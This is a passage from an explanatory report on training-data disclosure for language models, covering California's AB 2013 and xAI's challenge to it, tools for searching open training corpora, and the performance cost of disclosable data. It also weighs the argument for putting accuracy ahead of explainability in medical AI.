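If the printed phrase has the lowest loss of all the phrases tested, p is 0.001, which is the probability of this happening by chance if the model wasn't trained on it. But a model may not memorise a phrase that appears only once in its training data, and a developer might filter the phrase out. The test also needs the probabilities a model assigns to text the tester chose, which closed models generally don't provide. It can't help with an edition printed before the phrase was added.

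Omissions are even harder to detect. If a developer used ten datasets and truthfully named six, an outsider might confirm all six and never learn about the other four, because the outsider wouldn't know which text to test for.

### Specification, enforcement and impact

Campaigners for data disclosure often compare it to the nutrition facts on food. Shen and colleagues think the comparison also holds for the flaws of American food labeling, where errors are common and regulators rarely act. They describe three gaps between the aims of transparency laws and their results.

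The specification gap is a mismatch between a law's purpose and the disclosures it requires. AB 2013's supporters hoped it would help people protect their privacy, avoid biased systems and enforce copyright. For several of those aims, people need to be able to at least ask yes-or-no questions about the training data, but Shen and colleagues found that no current policy requires this. Legislators also weakened the bill after companies objected that it would expose trade secrets and be hard to comply with. They replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", and later allowed rough ranges for the data's size.

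The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone makes companies do. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped such testing, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Claims about training data are harder to check because nobody has a test for a training set equivalent to the laboratory test for vitamin C.

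AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The state would probably have to use its general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, compared with the EU's fines in the millions. The pharmacist could sue under that general law only if she lost money because the developer failed to disclose its training data, which is much harder to prove than the developer's use of her book. Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance, so the state seems to be preparing to enforce AB 2013.

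Even accurate disclosures might change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. For disclosure to have an effect, readers have to understand the information and have an alternative to switch to, and companies have to respond by improving their data rather than their wording. If every model that writes good news stories learned from copyrighted news, a reader who objects has no such alternative. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because companies risk less by over-reporting an allergen than by omitting it. Similarly, a developer can safely say that its data "may be protected by copyright", whatever the data contains.

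Shen and colleagues recommend laws with a single clear aim, a standard format and a responsible agency with enough money. They also suggest writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and charities, who can interpret them for everyone else. That seems more realistic than expecting a ward doctor to compare training summaries.

### Contents without reasons

A longer list of a dataset's contents might not be enough either. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that knowing what a dataset contains doesn't tell people why the material was included, and that they can't contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

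Suppose the hospital learns that the summariser's data included hardly any Spanish discharge letters. Perhaps the developer couldn't get more, thought translated ones would do, or used a quality filter that misclassified Spanish medical abbreviations as gibberish. The hospital could dispute any of these reasons, but each would need a different argument. Orr gives the real example of web crawlers, the programs that collect pages. Developers don't reveal how their crawlers choose pages, and research suggests these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. He adds that documentation written afterwards tends to present a messy series of judgement calls as a tidy procedure, which hides the points where someone could have decided otherwise.

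Orr's objection is strongest for bias and weakest for copyright. The pharmacist can ask for payment once she knows that the developer used her book, even if she doesn't know why. AB 2013 also requires developers to give some reasons, since they must explain how the data serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data. The published answers are too general to dispute, but regulators could demand more specific ones without a new law.

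### Why developers object

In its court filing against AB 2013, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI argues that developers should be able to keep the details of their training data secret. It says a model's quality depends on its data, so developers spend heavily on finding good sources that their rivals have overlooked. Once a list of those sources is public, its owner can't make it secret again. Buyers want to know how well a model performs, which they can find out by testing it. Competitors are best placed to use the list, because they could copy the model or improve their own, and then nobody would have much reason to look for better data. The law also covers models that predate it, whose developers chose their data expecting to keep the details confidential.

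This is a good argument for a buyer who cares only about accuracy and can test the product with secret questions. It doesn't address the pharmacist's concern, since no performance test can establish whether the developer used her book. It also doesn't apply to people who rely on public benchmarks. In *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, MLex (2026) quotes a legal brief, which warns that undisclosed data can hide benchmark contamination and personal information. CAIDP, one of the groups behind that brief, adds in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain texts from the training data is probably the best safeguard against models that help to build weapons. It also says that outsiders can't tell whether developers have removed them.

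A law could keep most of the training recipe secret and still serve some of these purposes. A rival would learn little from yes-or-no queries unless it submitted millions of documents, and a limit on queries could prevent that. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that California's separate law on frontier models lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. AB 2013 has no such provision.

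Developers also have a less noble reason for secrecy that may matter more: disclosure can get them sued. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as one of its sources. That July, several authors cited the paper in a lawsuit. Later the same month, Meta's paper on Llama 2 described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle claims over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. A $2,500 penalty for a vague summary is small by comparison, and Shen and colleagues conclude that breaking a transparency law can be the rational choice.

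A developer that broke no law could still object to disclosure because defending a lawsuit is expensive even if it wins. But the risk of litigation is a poor argument for secrecy in general, because some of those lawsuits are justified, and concealing unlawful copying harms the authors whose work was copied.

Privacy is a better reason to withhold data, and it applies most strongly to the fullest disclosures. Web text contains names, addresses and medical histories, and publishing a training set makes them easy to search. Even confirming that a document was in the training data can do harm. If the summariser's data included letters from an HIV clinic, a stranger who submitted a patient's letter and received a "yes" would learn the diagnosis. A developer could answer queries about published books and refuse those about private people, or require proof of identity. There is no equally simple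 way to remove private information from a trillion-word dataset before releasing it.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), it published a short summary of its own the next day, which it said revealed no trade secrets. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal ruled that it hadn't.

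The judge accepted that xAI had the right to sue, then considered three claims on limited evidence. He did not rule that the law is constitutional.

xAI claimed that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had written about the industry in general. It hadn't alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive.

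xAI's free speech claim came closest to succeeding. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI argued that California was dictating what the company must say about its products, partly to influence the views its models express. If consumers' curiosity were enough to justify such a duty, a state could make a business publish almost anything.

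The standard a court applies determines what the state must prove to defend a law like this. Under strict scrutiny, it must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the rule must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Courts use a more lenient test for some purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny because he thought AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, since it gives people information about products they might use. In the extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he writes that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information. But he also found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim, because further evidence might show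 that the summaries are of little use or that the law requires too much.

xAI's last claim was that the law is too vague to follow. Bernal agreed that "high-level summary" isn't perfectly clear on its own, but noted that a precise list of topics follows it. He left open what the law means by "training" data as opposed to data used in "development".

The company appealed, arguing that the only interest California had offered was "consumer curiosity" and that this isn't enough to justify the law, according to MLex's May 2026 report *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court*. California replied that transparency for the public is an important governmental interest, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, supports the state and argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)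 for a relaxed standard for laws that give people accurate information about products.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The lower court has paused its proceedings, but developers must still publish their summaries. The appeals court is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI, but its reasoning could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers think xAI will probably lose, but fear that a broad ruling in favour of strict scrutiny would endanger nearly any disclosure law, including California's rules for frontier models.

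California's lawyers say that AB 2013 calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a secret it would have to publish. Sokhansanj argues that the trade-secret claim becomes much weaker if the attorney general accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's. This is awkward for the law's supporters, because vaguer summaries make the law easier to defend in court but less useful to the pharmacist.

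### Searching the data of an open model

With a fully open model such as K2-Horizon, the pharmacist wouldn't need a summary, because a computer can quickly search the training text, which is more than anyone could read.

One method, developed by researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2 and called infini-gram, lists every position in the text and sorts the positions alphabetically by the words that follow, so that identical passages end up side by side. To find a sentence from the handbook, a program looks at the middle of the sorted list, checks whether the sentence belongs before or after that point, and repeats this on the remaining half. For N tokens this takes about log₂ N steps, or 44 for the 15.1 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pre-training. Doubling the data adds one step. Because the matches are next to each other, the program can also count them.

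The pharmacist could search the training data for a dozen distinctive sentences from different chapters of her book. If they all appeared in the same document, the data would almost certainly include the book. If only two appeared, in a document from a medical journal, she would probably have found a review.

Ai2's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, starts from the model's output instead. It searches the training data of Ai2's open models for long passages that match a reply word for word, and shows the documents within seconds. If the model writes that patients should stop warfarin five days before surgery, a doctor could see whether that sentence appears in a clinical guideline or in a forum post. With a closed model, she would have to trust the sentence or look for support elsewhere.

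A match between a model's reply and a training document doesn't show that the document caused the reply. The model may have learned the same advice from hundreds of differently worded pages that a search for exact matches would miss, and it could have written a common phrase without having seen that document. To test the cause, researchers would have to remove the relevant documents, retrain the model and compare the two models' replies. Open data make this possible, but retraining is expensive.

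A closed developer could run the same kind of index on its own servers and tell authors only whether their books match, without publishing the text. Outsiders would have to trust that the index was complete, but authors would learn far more than they do from today's summaries. A developer can let people search freely, as Ai2 and the K2 Team do, only if it trains on text it is able to publish, which rules out much of what its competitors use.

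## What training on disclosable data costs in performance

A model might be less accurate if its developer leaves out training text that they can't publish or would rather not admit to using. Publishing a list of the training sources can't itself make the model less accurate.

How much text a developer must leave out depends on the rule it follows. Under a mild rule, it trains on anything it is willing to publish for download, including web pages whose authors never gave permission. Under a stricter rule, it also leaves out sites whose owners have told AI companies not to collect their text. The strictest common rule allows only text that is out of copyright or has a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it.

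### Leaving out sites that object

Website owners can post a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers which pages they may not copy. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what it costs to respect these files. They define the data compliance gap (DCG) as the difference in performance between two models that differ only in whether their training text includes sites that have opted out. For a benchmark score S,

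$$\mathrm{DCG} = S_{\text{all sites}} - S_{\text{without opted-out sites}}$$

They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages that dated from before the block. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on 100 billion tokens from the full collection and the other on 100 billion tokens from the filtered one.

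Over ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 and the filtered model averaged 42.8. The filtered model's lead comes from a single test, Winogrande, where it scored 57.5 against 52.2 and guessing would score 50. On the other nine tests, the model trained on everything averaged 0.3 points higher. With only one training run of each kind, neither difference is strong evidence that leaving text out helps or hurts performance.

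The experiment could also have missed a real loss. Both models scored about 20% on CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers to each question, so they were probably guessing. Each model was trained on only a small part of its collection, so neither ran short of text. A frontier developer that already uses most of the good text it can find would have to replace the missing 8% with worse text or train repeatedly on the text it has.

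In narrower tests, the filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements that people had written to mislead language models. To test the effect of particular subjects, Fan and colleagues took a filtered model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without documents from nine medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central. Adding these documents raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on claims about public health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding news or mathematics documents instead changed either score by at most 1.1 points.

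This loss is modest, but it falls on the subject the hospital cares about, and a general average would hide it. The result doesn't show that medical text is more useful per word than news, because the medical documents contained about 10 billion tokens and the news documents only 1 billion. In a shorter version of the experiment, the medical documents barely changed these two scores but noticeably changed scores on a wider set of factual questions. That second effect was smaller in the longer experiment.

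The loss in general performance may be small partly because the filter misses a lot. It works by web address, so a *New York Times* article copied to a blog stays in the data if the blog allows crawlers. The share of documents containing a long word-for-word match with the newspaper's pages fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Fan and colleagues therefore measured the performance lost by obeying robots.txt, which is probably less than the loss from removing everything that owners wanted to keep out.

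### Using only openly licensed text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, tested the strictest rule. They collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, computer code, old books and YouTube transcripts. They rejected sources when they weren't confident that the copyright holder had granted the licence, and they avoided text written by language models because those models had usually been trained on unlicensed work.

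Kandpal and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on a cleaned version of the Common Pile beat the models trained on three earlier openly licensed collections on every test. But a model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, did best on most tests. The Common Pile model came first on MMLU and on ARC, a test of school science, but did clearly worse on tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest it did worse there because the Common Pile contains few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies or sport. A developer who trains only on openly licensed text might therefore lose a good deal of accuracy on everyday questions, but none on scholarly ones.

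The same team also trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens. It beat models of the same size and training length, including Meta's first LLaMA, on more than half the tests and was especially good at coding. A version trained on two trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2.

These results are encouraging, but Comma was compared with models from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since become better at selecting data. The results show that openly licensed text chosen with newer methods can match unlicensed text chosen with older ones. The comparison with FineWeb is less favorable and probably a better guide to the current loss in performance, although it used smaller models.

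The shortage of openly licensed text may be a bigger problem than its quality. Kandpal and colleagues reached two trillion tokens by going through the same mixture about twice, which repeated some sources up to 16 times. Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B, which beat Comma on most tests, on 36 trillion tokens. Training on that many tokens with the Comma mixture would repeat some sources almost 300 times. A better mixture would reduce the repetition, but nobody has shown that openly licensed text can support training on that scale.

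### Olmo 3 and Apertus

For larger models, the available evidence comes from comparisons of finished models from different developers. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on about 6 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, academic PDFs and code. They compared its largest reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which was trained on about six times as many tokens. Olmo did better on seven of the 16 tests they report, and Qwen on nine.

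Olmo's average is slightly higher (75.9 against 75.1), but only because of IFBench, a test of following unusual instructions, on which Olmo scored 68.1 and Qwen 37.3. Without IFBench, Qwen leads by 77.6 to 76.5. Qwen's largest lead is on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, at 67.3 to 57.5. The IFBench result is also uncertain. The developers of Apertus, another fully open model, tested the same version of Olmo and reported a score of 23.0, so the two teams must have run or scored the test very differently.

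Olmo 3 performed almost as well as a strong open-weight model despite a small training budget. Training took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. But its restrictions on training data are fairly mild. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the licence on a collection like Olmo's covers the collection and not the individual documents, so the people who wrote those documents may still object.

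Apertus, from the Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, follows stricter rules. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team applies opt-outs retroactively, so if a site opts out this year, they also drop copies from earlier years. The team uses no paywalled sources and excludes material with restrictive licences. It also ignores randomly chosen tokens when calculating the loss, which makes it harder for the model to memorise passages word for word.

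The team released the first Apertus models in September 2025 and improved them for Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026. These are average scores before post-training:

| Base model | General language | Factual knowledge | Reasoning, mathematics and code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 68.1 | 44.4 | 42.6 | 52.7 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 69.8 | 47.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 67.7 | 51.5 | 67.5 | 46.4 |
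| Qwen3.5 27B (open-weight) | 73.3 | 67.7 | 82.8 | 53.6 |

The data rules were largely not the cause of Apertus 1.0's poor mathematics. Apertus 1.5 follows the same rules and scores almost 16 points higher on reasoning, mathematics and code, after further training on a better selection of permitted data. Some of the remaining differences reflect each team's priorities. Apertus 1.0 was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, and Apertus 1.5 is still well ahead of Olmo on multilingual tests.

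The gaps can vary widely by task. After post-training, and without written reasoning, the smaller Apertus model, Apertus 1.5 8B, follows instructions slightly better than Qwen3.5 9B (87.1 against 84.3 on one standard test). But it solves 51.2% of the problems in a mathematics test on which Qwen solves 87.2%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones overall.

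### The strongest fully open model

The largest K2-Horizon model, released in September 2026, appears to be the strongest fully open model so far. It scores 31 on an index that combines many tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, a profile by a benchmarking firm. The median for comparable models is 18. *K2-Horizon* compares it with several rivals, including the open-weight GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 5:

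| Test | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified (using software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 71.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working in a command line) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87.3 | 89.5 | 91.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| AA-Omniscience (recalling facts) | 23.0 | 24.3 | 40.1 |

K2-Horizon is close to these models on some practical tasks and well behind on expert questions. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* puts two stronger models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4, at the top of the large open-weight models. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Kimi K3, an earlier version of K3.1 Pro, scored 57 on the firm's index at its launch in July 2026. K2-Horizon scored 31, but Artificial Analysis revises its index, so comparing the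 two scores directly could be misleading. Even so, the best fully open model is probably a long way behind the best open-weight ones.

The best open-weight models have been much closer to the best closed ones. In April 2026 the top open-weight score on the same index was 54 and the top closed score was 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Fully open models also compare better at small sizes. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) presents a fully open model from the chipmaker AMD that uses 2.8 billion parameters per token, and reports that it matches or beats open-weight models that use a similar number.

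### Why this distance doesn't measure the cost of openness

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than seven times as many as K2-Horizon, and uses about twice as many for each token. Its developer, Moonshot AI, might have built a better model than the K2 Team even with the same data. Companies with the most money and staff also have the most to lose by publishing their methods, so fully open models tend to come from universities, non-profits and other developers with smaller budgets.

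Later training matters too. K2-Horizon 32B scores 62.6 on Terminal-Bench, while the open-weight Qwen3.8 27B scores 79.8. Alibaba's undisclosed data may not account for all of that 17-point gap, because the K2 Team did no reinforcement learning on its 32B model. K2-Horizon 32B also beats Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B by 11 points.

If missing data were the main problem, it should show most clearly in how many facts a model knows. K2-Horizon's largest model trails the closed models by a wide margin on AA-Omniscience, but open-weight models vary just as widely, from 16.7 for MiniMax M3 to 41.6 for Inkling. Size could explain much of that difference, since larger models can store more facts and Inkling has more than twice as many parameters as either MiniMax M3 or K2-Horizon.

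The performance gap between fully open models and their rivals could also understate how much openness reduces performance. The K2 Team used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 to write most of the examples for K2-Horizon's final fine-tuning. Both models have open weights, but their developers haven't published the training data. A pharmacist who searched all of K2-Horizon's published data could still miss a handbook that one of those models was trained on. If every developer had to train only on disclosable data, the K2 Team might have had weaker models to generate its examples. Kandpal and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding text written by such models, but that meant they couldn't train Comma on a source of data available to its competitors.

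### What a fair test would need

To measure the performance loss at frontier scale, a developer would have to train two models with the same design and computing power, one on all the data it would normally use and the other only on data it could disclose. It would have to select the data for both with equal care and give both the same post-training, without examples written by models that had learned from the excluded text. The tests should include secret questions on specialised subjects such as medicine, because an average score can hide a loss in them. Respecting opt-outs and using only open licences are such different rules that each would need its own comparison.

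The developer would also have to repeat the training, because scores vary from run to run. If repeating a run typically changes the average score by half a point (a standard deviation of 0.5), detecting a true gap of one point reliably would take about four runs of each kind. The number of runs needed is

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.5}{1}\right)^2 \approx 4$$

Nobody is likely to train eight frontier models for this purpose, but a developer could train pairs of smaller models at several sizes and see whether the gap grows with size. It could then check the trend on a large model with Fan and colleagues' cheaper method, which adds the excluded text only near the end of training. In their longest experiment, that stage took about 6% of the tokens. The method gives only an approximation, since text may have a different effect when added late than when included from the start. Outsiders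 can't run the test on a closed developer's full data, so the companies that object to disclosure are best placed to measure how much it would reduce performance.

### If more sites opt out

The gap that Fan and colleagues measured reflects the web in January 2025. Opt-outs had risen quickly since mid-2023, and the paper's count of blocked crawlers stops in March 2025, so developers who respect opt-outs may now lose more than 8% of their text.

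Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers from the filtered data, whether or not they had opted out. This cut another 4% of the tokens and hardly changed the average score. The model did no worse on questions about recent or political facts, probably because other sites had republished the news or reported the same events. This overlap would protect performance less if the smaller sites opted out too. Larger models might also lose more performance, because they can memorise more of their training data.

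The loss in performance depends heavily on how developers treat sites that have expressed no preference. Xu and colleagues considered two rules for filtering a large collection of web pages with images. Excluding sites known to have opted out would remove about 2% of the images. Accepting only sites listed in their database of robots.txt files would remove about 96%. If a law required permission in advance, performance could therefore fall much further than in any experiment with opt-outs.

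Developers have some ways to limit the loss. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pre-training data are synthetic (written or rewritten by models), but this again raises the question of what those models learned from. The Common Pile includes medical articles with open licences, and more will become available if more funders require researchers to use such licences. A developer could also pay a medical publisher for its journals and name the publisher in its public summary. The hospital would then know that its model had learned from those journals, but the developer probably couldn't release the text, so the model would not be fully open.

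## The argument for putting accuracy first

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once asked people to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between an AI surgeon that couldn't explain how it worked and a human surgeon who could give an explanation but cured fewer patients. If the AI cured 90 patients in 100 and the human cured 80, choosing the human for the sake of an explanation would leave ten more patients in every 100 uncured.

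Business Reporter's *When it comes to AI it turns out things really are either* reports that an audience at a 2018 competition on explainable machine learning was given almost the same choice. They had to imagine needing a tumour removed. One option was a human surgeon who could answer every question about the operation, but whose patients had a 15% risk of dying from it.

Hinton's example relies on some generous assumptions. The patient knows both cure rates, and those rates measure the outcome the patient wants. The machine also performs the surgery itself, so no human can misuse its advice. A hospital choosing a language model usually knows only how often the model's outputs were right on some test, and its staff will decide how to use them.

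The general argument for accuracy has four premises:

1. A more accurate system gives better outcomes.
2. The most accurate system is opaque.
3. Proven reliability justifies relying on a system without an explanation.
4. Human experts, and much of medicine, are no easier to explain.

If all four claims are true, insisting on an explanation harms the people the system is supposed to help. The claim that the most accurate system is opaque is often false for tabular data, but so far it has been true for language models. The other three claims need more discussion.

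### London, Krishnan, and Durán and Jongsma

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of the argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism remains uncertain. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts the comparison up to a point: if doctors may prescribe a drug they can't explain, it seems they may also rely on an AI system they can't explain, provided it is generally reliable.

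London also thinks explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of the disease implied that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. He argues that trial results in medicine are often more trustworthy than the theories that explain them, so a doctor who insists on a theory may be relying on weaker evidence.

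London would treat AI systems much like drugs, which regulators approve for particular conditions. Developers would have to show that a system is accurate at a specific task, and regulators would limit its use to that task. He applies this to the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk. The model correctly predicted who would die under normal care, so a hospital could have used it to find patients who needed more than that. It was dangerous only as a guide to who could manage with less care, and nobody had tested it for that use. This is a fair defence of the model, although a readable rule linking asthma to low risk also helps people notice that such a test is needed.

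Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, which they can often achieve without it. Buijsman summarises her answers to three problems that might seem to require interpretability. People who want justification for believing an output can rely on the system's track record. People who worry about discrimination can compare the system's results across groups, and developers can correct many biases without understanding the model's computation. A doctor who disagrees with the system needs to know which features it used, but not how it combined them.

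Krishnan's answer on discrimination is the most convincing of these, because unequal error rates show up in the outputs. Her answer on disagreement is much weaker. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes how clinicians who can't understand a system's reasoning can't rationally settle a disagreement with it. Suppose a doctor suspects internal bleeding and the system rates the risk as low. Learning that the system used the patient's haemoglobin level doesn't help much, because the doctor needs to know whether it accounted for the blood sample being a day old.

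In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a system's results if they come from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is "dose-AI", an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right even though nobody can follow the calculation. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán calls this an externalist theory of knowledge, one in which a belief can be justified by facts the believer doesn't have access to.

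Reliability here involves more than a test score. Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators of it:

- Developers have compared the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They have checked whether the results reflect real features of the problem or are a product of the model's simplifications.
- The system, and the methods behind it, have a history of successes and failures that people can examine.
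- Experts in the field have judged the system and its results.

Expert judgement can rule out a system that tests well. Buijsman's example is a program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might be accurate on a test set, but experts would still reject it because they know that the shape of a face isn't a reliable sign of criminality.

Durán and Jongsma also criticise the usual alternative, which is to explain an opaque program with a second program. The second program needs checking too, so the same problem arises again. This is a strong objection to post-hoc explanations but a weak one to models that are readable from the start, such as a three-rule list for predicting arrests, because they don't need a second program to explain them. Durán and Jongsma seem undecided about transparency. They say that computational reliabilism doesn't require it, but later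 add it to their indicators and call it necessary for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

Their conclusion is also more cautious than Hinton's example suggests. They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a system's result without being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the prediction and want to keep the baby safe. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the paper's arguments compelling but see reasons for fear, starting with this difference between justified belief and justified action.

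### Do people make better decisions with better advice?

More accurate outputs lead to better outcomes only if people use them well. Hinton himself made a related mistake in 2016, when he said there was no need to train new radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he now says he focused too narrowly on image analysis and that AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them.

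Buijsman challenges the accuracy-first argument using studies of how people respond to AI advice. He assumes for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, and argues that a more accurate system can still lead to worse outcomes.

In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, so they had probably stopped checking the advice carefully. Experience made recruiters better at working with the weaker system but worse at working with the stronger one.

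People can also ignore good advice. Max Schemmer and colleagues asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were deceptive, showed them the verdict of a system that was 86% accurate, and let them change their answers. Participants were right 55.5% of the time without the system's help and 53.9% with it. Buijsman attributes this result to stubbornness, since people who disagreed with the system kept their own answer 72% of the time.

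Stubbornness can explain why people gained little, but not why they got worse. When two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. If people had followed the system in 28% of disagreements, whether or not it was right, their accuracy would have changed by

$$0.28 \times (86 - 55.5) \approx 8.5 \text{ points}$$

They should therefore have reached about 64%. Either people mostly switched when the system was wrong, or it was less than 86% accurate on the reviews they saw. The experiment is still evidence that people can waste good advice, but it doesn't show that an 86% accurate adviser normally makes people do worse.

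Telling people how accurate a system is doesn't help them much in deciding when to trust it. In a study by Ming Yin and colleagues, participants agreed with a system 81% of the time when they were told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when they were told it was 60% accurate. Seeing how the system performed had a somewhat larger effect. Agreement settled at around 75% when participants saw it get 55% of cases right, and at 85% to 90% when they saw it get every case right.

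Language models can make their users' work worse. In an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, GPT-4 raised individual performance on product innovation by 40%, but the consultants' ideas became 41% less diverse as a group. On a business problem where GPT-4 lacked some of the context, consultants who used it did 23% worse than those who worked alone. A short training session on how to use GPT-4 widened the gap, with trained consultants doing 29% worse than the control group and untrained users 16% worse.

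### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

The harm from too much or too little trust is an argument for explanations only if explanations reduce it. Buijsman reports that common methods, such as scores for how important each input was, make little or no difference to how well people perform. He notes that people in these studies didn't get better at predicting the system's outputs either, so the explanations probably hadn't helped them understand it. It is reasonable to infer that the studies are weak evidence about what real understanding would do, but this also means that its benefits remain mostly untested.

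Results are more encouraging for explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check. In a few studies, these reduced people's reliance on wrong advice and improved their decisions. Nicolas Spatola tested something similar with a chatbot that helped people solve reasoning puzzles, showing some people only its answers and others explanations as well. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and continued to do so after its accuracy dropped. The more they had relied on it while it was accurate, the worse they did overall.

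An explanation that helps people catch mistakes can make up for lower accuracy. Suppose an opaque summariser makes errors in 50 of 1,000 summaries and staff catch 10% of the faulty ones, so 45 reach doctors. If a readable summariser makes errors in 80 but staff catch half of those, only 40 reach doctors.

This result depends on how much better staff become at catching errors. They would have to catch at least 44% of the readable model's errors to match the opaque one. Staff may also "correct" summaries that were right. If a model makes E errors in N summaries, staff catch a share c of them, and they spoil a share f of the correct summaries, the number of faulty summaries that remain is

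$$E(1-c) + (N-E)f$$

If explanations led staff to spoil 1% of the readable model's 920 correct summaries, about 49 faulty summaries would remain. The opaque model would then be the better choice again, provided staff didn't spoil any of its summaries. A fluent but wrong explanation could also reassure staff, so that they catch fewer errors.

The hospital might be able to catch more errors while keeping the opaque summariser. It could link each drug in the summary to the relevant line of the record and warn staff about any drug in the record that the summary leaves out. If staff then caught half of the 50 errors, 25 would remain. Staff would know when the model had dropped a drug, even though nobody would know why. When people can check an output against independent evidence, the hospital can have both the more accurate model and good oversight. They can't do this with a prediction that a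 patient will die within a year, because there is nothing yet to compare it with.

### The reply to London

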